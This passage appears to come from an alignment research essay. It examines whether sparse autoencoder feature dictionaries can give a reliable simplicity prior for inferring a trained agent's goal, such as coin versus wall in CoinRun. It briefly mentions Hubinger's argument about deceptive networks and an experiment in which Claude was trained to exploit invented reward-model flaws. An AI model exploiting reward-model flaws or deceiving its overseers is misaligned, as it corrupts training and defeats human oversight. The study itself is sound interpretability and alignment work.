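The first researcher starts with odds of about 16,000 to 1 for the coin, and the second with odds of about 17 billion to 1 for the wall. These figures leave out the bits for the weights. Including them at 4 bits per weight would raise the odds to about 262,000 to 1 and 4.4 trillion to 1.

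Now suppose the researchers move the coin, and each episode they watch favours the coin by 4 to 1. After 17 episodes, the combined evidence favours the coin by 4¹⁷ (or 2³⁴) to 1, which brings the second researcher to even odds and the first to 2⁴⁸ to 1 for the coin. After four more episodes, the second researcher's odds are 256 to 1 for the coin, so about twenty informative episodes are enough to make the two agree. This assumes that each episode is independent evidence, which is doubtful if the levels are alike.

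### Training runs that differ only in the seed

Paulo and Belrose used a fairly strict comparison to find the 30% overlap between two dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. They paired each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized average similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time, which still allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two directions. For dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, the overlap was 42%.

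Pooling features from more training runs makes the dictionary more complete, but only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, and about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In the trend they fitted, the share of unmatched features levels off above zero as SAEs are added, so pooling more runs may never produce a complete list of features.

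If each feature in one dictionary had an independent 30% chance of recurring in a second, the chance that all three features in a three-feature goal would recur is less than 3%. It might still be possible to express the goal in the second dictionary, but with other features and probably a different number of them.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a more reassuring result in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with two different seeds and found similar features. Paulo and Belrose suggest that such results reflect smaller dictionaries and a different type of SAE. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 directions and about 26,000 stayed in use, close to the size of the Pythia dictionaries with 42% overlap.

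The type of SAE matters more clearly. Braun and colleagues used the L1 penalty on activations, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used *TopK* SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input and set the rest to zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared several types on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. These two pairs of SAEs reconstruct the activations about equally well:

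| SAE type | Active features per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The L1 SAE needs almost three times as many active features as the first TopK SAE to do equally well. Interpretability researchers usually count that as a defect, but a prior over goals depends on how many features are used to describe a goal, not how many are active on each input. The L1 SAE's dictionary is more repeatable, so it may be the better choice here.

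The features also depend on what the SAE is trained to reproduce. The usual kind reconstructs the activations of one layer. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs only to preserve the network's final output, and these learned quite different features with each seed. This is a problem for a prior over goals, which should use features that affect the output, because many different sets of features seem to preserve the output equally well. A third kind, which also had to reproduce the activations of later layers, was consistent between seeds, like the usual kind. It used about 15,000 features, compared with 26,000 for the usual kind, and had about 37 active at a time, compared with 69. It also did slightly less damage to the network's predictions.

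Someone who checks a prior against several public dictionaries could easily overestimate how much the dictionaries agree, because they may share a random seed. The Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

### Larger dictionaries split some features and combine others

There is good evidence that dictionaries of different sizes divide the same scene differently, as the example requires. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary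 already captured the same information, and they could instead replace its similar features with the new one.

In the SAE with 1,536 features, 879 had a close relative among the 768 features of the smallest SAE, and 657 did not. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, reconstruction error rose by 0.589 in the smallest SAE and by 0.293 in the larger one, so the smallest SAE had lost some information about the phrase.

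A larger dictionary is known to cause *feature splitting*, in which several narrower features replace one broad feature, as happens with coins in dictionary B. Leask and colleagues also found the reverse, where one feature in the large dictionary combines several from the small one. They illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because SAE training rewards using few entries at a time, and a blue square would then activate one entry instead of two.

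Changing the dictionary can reverse which goal the prior favours. In the six-entry dictionary, "blue things" takes one entry and "blue squares" takes two, so the prior favours blue things by 6 to 1. In the nine-entry dictionary, "blue squares" takes one entry and "blue things" takes three, so the prior favours blue squares by 81 to 1. Brown and Young's maze agents raise the same choice between a colour and a coloured shape. A researcher who used SAE features to predict whether an agent trained on a red cross pursues red things or only red crosses could get either answer by changing the size of the dictionary.

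To find out how often large dictionaries combine features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The second SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time.

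A goal about Einstein would thus take one entry from the large dictionary and six from the small one. The five extra entries, at 11.2 bits each, add 56 bits. Switching to the small dictionary would therefore lower the goal's odds, relative to a goal that takes one entry in both, from even to less than one in ten quadrillion. Even six entries may describe the goal only roughly, because the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

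Reconstruction kept improving up to the largest dictionary, so there is no natural size at which to stop. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. This is reasonable for steering a model or detecting a topic, because a researcher can measure success at those tasks. Someone inferring an unknown goal has no such measure, and choosing the dictionary that makes a favoured goal look simple would defeat the purpose of a prior.

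### Features with exceptions

Because of *feature absorption*, an entry can also fail to activate on some inputs that its label describes. Paulo and Belrose mention a dictionary with one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". In principle, "lion" should activate both, but training can reduce the number of active entries by adding the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" entry. The general entry then stays inactive on that word.

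*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied feature absorption by testing how well SAEs recover a word's first letter from a model's activations. The SAEs varied widely, and none matched an ordinary linear probe. SAEs with few active features tended to learn letter features that were usually right when active but missed many words. Those with many active features detected more words but also responded to words starting with other letters. Adjusting the training settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

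*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a typical result as a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%. Several other features often cover the missing words between them. A prior that counts entries would then give a strange goal a higher probability than a natural one. If dictionary B had a coin entry that missed 5% of coins and one further entry covered those, "get coins, with arbitrary exceptions" would take 17 bits and "get coins" would take 34. The odds would be 131,072 to 1 in favour of the goal with exceptions, even with no evidence that the agent ignores any coins.

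*SAEBench* offers a way to count the SAE features a concept needs. It trains a probe on the most informative feature, then on the best two, and so on, and counts each addition that improves the score by more than a set threshold. Applying this method to a CoinRun agent would replace the invented numbers for "coin" and "wall" with measured counts, though these would depend on the threshold.

Combination could cause a worse problem in CoinRun than splitting or absorption does. In standard levels, the coin and the long wall both come into view at the end. An SAE trained on activations from those levels could represent the pair with one entry, so that only one entry is active instead of two. The dictionary might then have no separate entry for either, and a prior built from it could not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall. Training the SAE on levels with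 moved coins would favor separate entries, provided the agent's activations distinguish the coin from the wall.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

People who defend simplicity priors have a standard answer to the objection that simplicity depends on language. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently proved what is now known as the *invariance theorem*. It applies to *universal* languages, those in which one can write any possible program. Let L_U(G) be the length in bits of the shortest program that states G in language U. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that

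|L_U(G) − L_V(G)| ≤ c for every G.

A program written in language V will run in language U if an interpreter for V is placed before it. The interpreter's length is the same for every program, so translation adds at most that length. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Changing the language can therefore change the odds between any two goals by a factor of at most 2²ᶜ, so a fixed amount of evidence is enough to overcome the choice of language.

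A feature dictionary is not a universal language. It is a list of terms that one can add together, with no way to define a new term and use it again. Suppose each feature in dictionary A corresponds to m entries in dictionary B. A goal that names n features in A then costs

n (m log₂ K_B − log₂ K_A)

more bits in B, where K_A and K_B are the sizes of the two dictionaries. This amount grows with n, so no constant covers every goal. With m = 3 and the sizes above, the difference is 37 bits for a goal with one feature and 370 bits for a goal with ten. The odds between goals can change without limit in the same way. If two goals take ten entries each in A, their odds are even. If B splits every feature of the first goal into three and keeps those of the second whole, the odds become 2³⁴⁰ to 1.

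Embedding each dictionary in a programming language would make the theorem apply again. A program could start with a table that defines all of A's entries in terms of B's, and then state its goal in A's terms. If each definition uses three entries at 17 bits each, a table for 16,384 features takes about 836,000 bits. At 2 bits of evidence per episode, a researcher would need more than 400,000 episodes to outweigh a difference that large. A better translation might be much shorter, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one short enough to make it useful in practice.

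The formula also assumes that every feature in A has an equivalent in B. Leask and colleagues' "make sure" feature suggests this is sometimes false.

### Goals the dictionary cannot state

If no combination of dictionary entries can express a goal, the prior gives that goal a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The usual protection is to reserve some probability for goals the dictionary cannot express, which also requires deciding what behaviour to expect from a network with those goals.

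Suppose a researcher reserves 1% of the prior for "something this dictionary can't express" and assumes that such a goal would lead to any surprising action with probability 0.5. If the best goal the dictionary can express gives each surprising action a probability of 0.05, then each such action multiplies the odds of a goal outside the dictionary by 10. The odds start at 1 to 99 and are about even after two surprising actions. The researcher would then know that the dictionary probably lacks something important, but not what it lacks or what the agent will do next.

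One percent may well be too low. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, so if a goal depends on one such feature, any particular dictionary has about a one in four chance of lacking it. Going by the figures from Paulo and Belrose, the risk is higher for larger dictionaries. But a goal can sometimes be stated even when its feature is missing, because a sum of other entries may point in nearly the same direction.

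As a last resort, a researcher can write out a goal's direction number by number. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so at 8 bits each this takes 6,144 bits. Every direction then has a nonzero probability, but 2⁻⁶¹⁴⁴ is zero for practical purposes. It is more useful to reserve some probability that doesn't shrink as the description gets longer.

### Averaging over dictionaries

If there is no reason to prefer one dictionary, it is natural to average the priors from several. In the two-dictionary example, the probability of "get the coin" against "reach the wall" is about 0.99994 with A and less than one in ten billion with B. The average is 0.49997, so the odds are almost even. One episode that favours the coin 4 to 1 then moves the odds to about 4 to 1, whereas with B alone the same episode would leave the probability of "get the coin" close to zero.

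The odds depend on the order of the steps. This calculation first makes the probabilities of the two rivals add up to 1 in each dictionary and then averages across the dictionaries. If the researcher instead adds the raw weights, 2^(−cost), the coin gets about 2⁻¹⁴ from A and the wall about 2⁻¹⁷ from B, so the odds are 8 to 1 for the coin. This happens because A is the smaller dictionary, so its entries have shorter names. Normalising over every goal that each dictionary can express, up to the same maximum length, also gives 8 to 1, because B spreads its probability over more goals.

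Averaging provides the kind of guarantee that the invariance theorem fails to provide for feature lists. With M dictionaries, the average probability of a goal is at least 1/M of its highest probability in any of them:

P̄(G) ≥ max P_i(G) / M.

With M dictionaries, a goal that is simple in only one of them therefore loses at most log₂ M bits. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs for their main experiment. With that many dictionaries, the loss is at most 6.6 bits, which about three episodes would offset if each favored the goal 4 to 1.

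The researcher still has to decide which dictionaries to include. If nine resemble B and one resembles A, the odds are about 9 to 1 for the wall, and training more large SAEs would push them higher without any new evidence about the agent. This decision matters much less than the earlier choice of a single dictionary, which could change the odds by a factor of 2⁴⁸. It could matter even less if the researcher first averaged over seeds for each size and type and then gave every size and type equal weight. Averaging can't recover a feature that every SAE misses. Where the dictionaries disagree strongly, it gives nearly even odds, so the prior is useful only for goals that most dictionaries rank in the same order.

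### Keeping only the features that recur

Another approach is to build the prior from features that recur across separately trained dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment gives some support for this. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting point, and found that about 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest were in between.

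They then tested how much each group mattered by removing features from the SAE's reconstruction and putting the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). Removing stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. Stable features therefore carry most of the signal that GPT-2 uses to predict text.

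Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features but only 11.3% of stable ones, and mentioned phrases for 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones. A candidate goal is more likely to concern something like a phrase's meaning than a fragment of a word, so dropping the unstable features would usually remove little that the prior needs.

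When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features got descriptions that scored well, even though the network had learned nothing. Few of these features recurred from one seed to the next. A researcher who kept every feature with a convincing description could therefore build a detailed prior over the goals of a network that has none. Checking whether the features recur across seeds would probably expose the mistake.

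Stable features can also form a working dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. During further training, some features drifted towards less stable directions, so those directions probably help somewhat with reconstruction.

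Testing whether features are stable across seeds doesn't determine how finely a dictionary should divide the world. Every run with 131,072 features might split coins into the same three features, while every run with 16,384 might represent them with one. All of these features would pass the test, but the two priors would still favour opposite conclusions. Also requiring features to recur across dictionary sizes would help, but it would probably discard the finer features that only larger dictionaries represent.

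A rarely active feature may also matter more for a goal than for predicting ordinary text. The masking test measured average effects, but an agent that behaves normally except when it sees one unusual signal could depend on a feature that is almost never active. A filter for stability might remove that feature. Longer training doesn't solve this. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, and that share had nearly stopped falling.

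### Subspaces instead of single features

Features that change between training seeds may be different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because an SAE can cover a plane with many different sets of directions.

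In experiments on GPT-2, the subspace containing one run's unstable features closely matched the subspaces from other runs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE also did about as well on others. A prior could therefore specify the subspace, which is repeatable, without specifying which direction within it the goal uses.

The subspaces are too large for this to be a big improvement. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues use, the unstable features occupy about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. In GPT-2, the unstable features occupy more than 450 dimensions. Two randomly chosen subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal, so the match between runs is less striking than it would be for a plane. Naming such a subspace gives little information about a goal, and specifying a direction within it at 8 bits per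 dimension takes over 3,600 bits. Gerasimov and colleagues also point out that their evidence doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes subspaces the basic units of the dictionary and tests whether this reduces absorption, on first letters and on families of related concepts. If one direction can't capture a concept, one subspace might replace the several entries otherwise needed. A prior would then need a rule for how many bits to assign to a two-dimensional entry compared with a one-dimensional one.

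### Ordered and identifiable dictionaries

Changing how SAEs are trained can also make the features they learn more consistent between runs. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, did this by giving the features a fixed order. During training, their method repeatedly cuts the list off after some entry and reconstructs the activations using only the features before the cut. As a result, the features that contribute most to the reconstruction move to the front of the list.

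This method provably recovers the true features in the right order if the activations are exact sums of a few true features with positive weights, those features are different enough for the sums to have only one solution, and each feature's frequency determines its place in the order. On artificial data that roughly met these conditions, the average similarity between learned and true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE.

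Results on real models were mixed. SAEs with 4,096 features, trained on Google's open language model Gemma-2 2B, ordered their features fairly consistently across seeds, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Features near the front were more repeatable than those of an earlier method that orders features in groups, but this reversed somewhere between the 1,024th and 2,048th feature, and the ordered SAEs were less repeatable on average over the whole dictionary. In tests on a smaller model, repeatability and consistency of order both fell by a further 0.1 to 0.2 when the two SAEs were trained on different text datasets, so the choice of training data also affects the dictionary.

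Ordering the features would be useful to a prior because early entries can have shorter codes. In one standard code, the entry in position j takes 2⌊log₂ j⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the feature for coins were in position 40 in one run and 60 in another, it would take 11 bits both times, while an entry in position 3,000 would take 23. Carlsmith's imaginary database of concepts was also ordered, from simplest to most complex. The SAE's training method instead orders features by how much each helps to reconstruct activations, and nobody has shown that early features are easier for a network to adopt as goals. The rare features, which come late in the order, are also the least repeatable.

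*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as *identifiable* if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same *codes*, the lists of features active on each input. Similar dictionaries don't guarantee similar codes. Suppose a dictionary has two entries that point east and north, and two more that point slightly off east and slightly off north. Either pair can produce any point in the plane, so two SAEs with this dictionary could describe the same activations equally well with different features.

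A shared dictionary may not be enough to determine the value of a goal written as a weighted sum of feature activations. Two researchers could use the same entries with the same weights and still calculate different values for the same screen if their encoders activate different entries.

Nelson and colleagues prove that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique if reconstruction is good, the data are varied enough and features that occur together are sufficiently distinct. The last condition says, roughly, that

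(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖D z‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

for a small δ, where D is the dictionary and z is any code that uses features from two of the inputs. In other words, a sum of features should be about as long as its list of activations implies, which rules out sets of features that nearly duplicate or cancel each other. While checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, they found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

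They made three changes to the standard TopK SAE, adding each to the ones before. They allowed negative activations, penalised dictionaries that violate the condition, and gave the encoder several steps to choose its features. To compare two runs, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. These are the averages on Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per input:

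| SAE | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative activations | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two standard SAEs agree on about 23 of the 40 features active on a typical input. Allowing negative activations raises this to about 31. The full method was almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data, but on real activations it was less repeatable than the standard SAE, even though it reconstructed them best. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem comes mainly from how training searches for a solution, and say that codes are still far from perfectly stable on real activations.

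The most successful change, allowing negative activations, has a small side benefit for describing goals. SAEs that allow only positive activations often contain two entries for opposite directions. With negative activations, one entry can represent both directions, and one bit in a goal's description specifies the preferred sign. "Seek coins" and "avoid coins" then always take the same number of bits to describe, whereas an ordinary dictionary might lack an entry for one of them.

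A fully identifiable SAE would let two researchers who chose the same size, sparsity and training data arrive at the same prior. Nelson and colleagues' theorem compares runs of one design, so it can't be used to choose between designs. All their dictionaries had 4,096 features, and an equally identifiable dictionary eight times as large could still split the coin into three entries and give the wall only one.

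## The circularity of taking the prior from the network being judged

A feature-based prior is circular because it comes from the network whose goal is in question, and this would be true even if every training run produced the same dictionary. The network's features and behaviour come from the same training, so using both may count the same evidence twice. The goal may also have shaped the features that make it look simple. And people decide which features to extract and what to call them, so their expectations can influence the prior.

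### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a researcher thinks a CoinRun agent is equally likely to be pursuing the coin or the right-hand wall. They delete the coin from a screen and find that the activations in the agent's last layer don't change. Assume this would happen with 80% of agents that pursue the wall and 10% of agents that pursue the coin, because sometimes the way ahead is the same with or without the coin. The odds become 8 to 1 for the wall, a probability of 89%.

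The researcher now uses these odds as the prior and turns to the agent's behaviour. With the coin deleted, the agent gives every action the same probability as before. The last layer determines those probabilities, and the researcher already knows that its activations didn't change. The unchanged behaviour is therefore certain under either goal, and the probability that the agent pursues the wall stays at 89%. Taken alone, the unchanged behaviour is eight times as probable for an agent that pursues the wall, but using it to raise the odds to 64 to 1, or 98.5%, would count the same evidence twice.

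The correct rule follows from writing out the joint probability of a goal g, the activations A and the behaviour B:

P(g, A, B) = P(g) P(A|g) P(B|A, g).

Dividing by P(A, B), which is the same for every goal, gives

P(g|A, B) ∝ P(g) P(A|g) P(B|A, g).

The researcher's mistake was to use P(B|g) in place of P(B|A, g). The two are equal only if, for a given goal, knowing the activations doesn't help to predict the behaviour. In the example, the activations fully determine the behaviour, so P(B|A, g) is 1 for both goals. Many real cases will fall between these two extremes. If the agent's behaviour on some other screen were still twice as probable under the wall goal given the activations, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

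Because the rule treats activations as evidence, a feature-based prior stands in for P(g) P(A|g), the weight a goal g has after someone has observed the activations A. It can still be the starting point for judging behaviour B, provided the next step uses P(B|A, g).

The researcher must set the prior P(g) before seeing the activations, so they can't state it in a dictionary learned from those activations. They need another vocabulary, such as English, program code or the dictionary of a different network, and the objections that simplicity depends on language apply to that vocabulary too. The researcher still has to choose one, although good measurements of the network can outweigh a poor choice.

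Estimating P(A|g) is also hard. The most direct way is to train many networks, determine their goals by testing them in situations where rival goals would lead to different actions, and count how often each kind of activation occurs with each goal. This is feasible for small maze agents, but it would be very expensive for large language models, few of which have known goals.

### When statisticians reuse data

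Statisticians often let the data influence a prior and then apply Bayes' rule to the same data. In *empirical Bayes*, the prior for an unknown quantity θ has an adjustable setting λ, and the usual method picks the value that makes the observed data X most probable:

λ̂ = the λ that maximises ∫ p(X|θ) π(θ|λ) dθ.

Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, worked out when this shortcut agrees with an ordinary Bayesian analysis as data accumulate. A weak form of agreement requires the empirical Bayes answer to converge on the true θ, whatever its value. Their theorem assumes that different values of θ lead to different distributions of data. Goals violate this assumption because different goals can produce the same behavior on ordinary CoinRun levels, so watching more of those levels will never correct a prior that the first levels distorted.

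The two analyses agree in a stronger sense if they also give the same degree of confidence, and whether they do depends on how high the prior density at the true value can be. Suppose the weight of one feature in a goal has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance λ. If the true weight is 2, the prior density at 2 is highest when λ = 4, and it is finite. If the true weight is 0, the density at 0 grows without limit as λ shrinks toward 0, and the empirical Bayes result becomes overconfident. Almost every weight in a sparse goal is zero, so giving each weight its own adjustable variance would cause this problem for almost all of them.

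Petrone and colleagues also discuss an example from Scott and Berger that carries over directly to dictionaries. Each of m candidate variables has a probability p of being in the model, so a particular model with k variables has a prior proportional to

p^k (1 − p)^(m−k).

The spike-and-slab prior gives the same weight to every set of k features, out of m, that a goal could use. Scott and Berger showed that the estimate of p, the prior probability that the goal uses any given feature, can be exactly 0 or 1. An estimate of 0 amounts to certainty that no feature matters.

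Petrone and colleagues call it a cleaner solution to put a prior on the setting itself. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, averaging over them gives a particular set of k features the probability

∫ p^k (1 − p)^(m−k) dp = 1 / [(m + 1) C(m, k)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. With 1,024 features, a goal that uses none of them takes 10 bits, a goal with one takes 20 and a goal with two takes 29. The cost per feature is close to the 10 bits needed to name an entry, and nobody has to tune p to the behaviour. This cures the overconfidence, but two goals that predict the same behaviour remain just as hard to tell apart.

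### Separate data for features and behaviour

The rules are stricter in *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds how often a learned predictor will be wrong on new data. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) starts from the standard requirement that the prior be independent of the sample, though it may depend on the distribution the sample comes from. A common way to meet this requirement is to build the prior from one part of the data and calculate the bound on the other. According to *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), the prior can then depend on the first part in any way.

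Splitting can be worth the loss of data. In *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021), the bound includes a penalty of

[ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ) ] / n,

where P is the prior over predictors, Q is the distribution that learning arrives at, KL(Q‖P) measures how far apart they are, n is the number of examples in the evaluation part, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. Say a researcher has 1,000 examples and sets δ to 0.05. With a prior chosen in advance and a KL term of 100, the penalty is 0.107. If 500 examples go into building a better prior, and the KL term drops to 10, the penalty is 0.034 even though only 500 examples remain. Using all 1,000 for both purposes would appear to give 0.017, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

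A prior may also draw on the whole sample if it is *differentially private*, meaning that changing any one data point can change the probability of any resulting prior only slightly. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) warns that a weaker condition, low mutual information between prior and data, is not enough. Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even if the prior depends heavily on the data in a few bad cases. An SAE trained on billions of activations probably depends very little on any one of them, but ordinary SAE training provides no proof of this.

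For a CoinRun agent, splitting would mean recording activations on one set of levels and watching behaviour on another. The researcher would no longer count both an activation and the action the network calculated from it. But the same weights produce the activations and the behaviour. If the last layer ignores coins in the first set of levels, it probably ignores them in the second, so the activations still help to predict the behaviour, and P(B|A, g) still differs from P(B|g).

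In PAC-Bayes, a prior may depend on the distribution, and the network is part of that distribution. The guarantee would then cover how well a goal hypothesis predicts this network's actions on more levels of the same kind. "Get the coin" and "reach the wall" both predict those actions well. The bound gives no information about levels with moved coins, because they come from a different distribution.

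A bigger change is to treat each trained network as one data point and build the prior only from other networks with the same design and training as the one being judged. Brown and Young's salience matrix comes close to this, since it predicted the preferences of agents whose training sequences were left out of the fit. A prior built from other networks can't count an agent's own behaviour twice, but it misses whatever is peculiar to that agent, such as the preference for a white gem that only one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 agents clearly developed.

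### Features that exist because of the goal

Separating the data doesn't help if the goal created the features. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that an agent's description of the world and its evaluation of the world arise together from its goal. They define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal g as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form a *telic state*, from the Greek for "end" or "purpose". The agent's representation of its situation is the collection of these states,

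S_g = Δ(H) / ∼_g,

where Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences and ∼_g groups the ones that g ranks equally.

Their example is a walk to the park. Six routes are equivalent for someone who only wants to get there, but for someone who also wants coffee on the way, they divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. Similarly, a person crossing a road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while a person hailing a taxi needs to represent which cars are taxis and whether they are free.

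If trained networks work this way, an agent that pursues coins will have a convenient feature for coins, and an agent that pursues the wall will have one for walls. A description-length prior would then correctly favour coins for the first agent and the wall for the second. It would be right because having each goal made that goal's description short, not because training tends to produce simple goals.

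This is a reason to use short descriptions as evidence about a finished network, through P(A|g). They don't help explain why training produced the network's goal, or predict which goal training will produce next time. Hubinger's argument about deceptive networks depends on such a prediction, so measurements on a network that already has its goal can't do much to support it.

Amir and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and cite neuroscience findings that fit it, for example that place cells, which track an animal's location, favor goal locations. They tested no trained networks. The framework also leaves the boundaries between features partly open, because the goal alone doesn't determine where one state ends and the next begins. To allow for noise, Amir and colleagues treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than some tolerance ε. With ε = 0.1,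 a 50% chance is equivalent to 60%, and 60% to 70%, but 50% is not equivalent to 70%.

Plenty of evidence contradicts a strong version of the idea, that a network represents only what matters to its goal. Hilton and colleagues found a coin detector in an agent that ran past coins. Othello-GPT represents the whole board whether it learned from experts or from random legal moves. Language models have a concept of villainy before anyone fine-tunes them to misbehave. Amir and colleagues themselves expect experiences that serve the same goal to differ in sensation and movement, and to converge only in more abstract processing.

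Finding a feature is usually weaker evidence about a goal than failing to find it. For example, if 98% of coin-seeking agents and 60% of wall-seeking agents have a coin feature in their later layers, finding the feature multiplies the odds that an agent seeks coins rather than walls by 98/60, or about 1.6. Its absence multiplies those odds by 2/40, or 1/20.

This lopsidedness favours the presence rule, which only cuts the weight of goals whose features the network seems to lack. The rule is hard to abuse, because a goal gains almost nothing from having a prominent feature or a short description. But it gives up most of what a feature-based prior was supposed to do, since the remaining goals still need weights from another source. The rule can still count the same evidence twice. If a missing coin feature has already lowered the odds that the coin is the goal, the behaviour that follows from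 the feature's absence shouldn't lower them again.

### Features from before the goal

When developers train a goal in a separate stage, a researcher can take the features from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the network, from before that stage. The goal didn't exist yet, so it can't have shaped the features, and no behaviour resulting from it can be counted twice. A prior built from such a checkpoint is a real forecast. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues made forecasts of this kind when they predicted where fine-tuned models would misbehave, though they used activations directly and did not write out rival goals.

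An old feature dictionary may lack the feature that matters. Claude learned about the 52 invented flaws of reward models during the experiment, so a dictionary made before the experiment would probably have no entry for them. A checkpoint saved after Claude had read documents about the flaws, but before it was trained to exploit them, should contain the new concepts. That checkpoint would be a good place to test a feature-based prior, as long as the documents hadn't already begun to change the model's goals.

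Agents like those in CoinRun have no stage of training at which they have learned their features but not yet their goal. The untrained network can neither see the level nor run to the right, and it learns both during the same training. Halfway through, it has some features and perhaps the beginnings of a goal. To choose a checkpoint with the features but not the goal, a researcher would have to know when the goal formed, which requires knowing what the goal is.

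### Green, grue and the choice of features

Even if the prior comes from an early checkpoint, people still choose and name the checkpoint's features. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how much can depend on such choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains the problem that started the argument, which Goodman called the "new riddle of induction".

Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman invented the word *grue* for things that are either examined before some future time t and green, or not examined before t and blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. The same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

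The same choice arises for a maze agent that learns to reach green objects, if t is the end of training. The goals "reach green things" and "reach grue things" fit its training equally well, but an agent with the second goal would start looking for blue things after training.

Whether "green" or "grue" is the simpler goal depends on the language used to define them. In English, "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions a time t. Goodman also defined *bleen*, which applies to blue things before t and green things afterwards. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the more complicated word, because it means grue before t and bleen afterwards. The same reversal occurred with "black" and "mine" in Othello, with the player's turn in place of the time.

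This is a special case of a wider problem with simplicity, which depends on the language used to describe things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a circle, whose equation is r = a in polar coordinates but x² + y² = a² in Cartesian ones. Measures based on data compression have the same problem, because someone has to specify which regularities count, those of colour or those of "grolor", the family to which grue and bleen belong.

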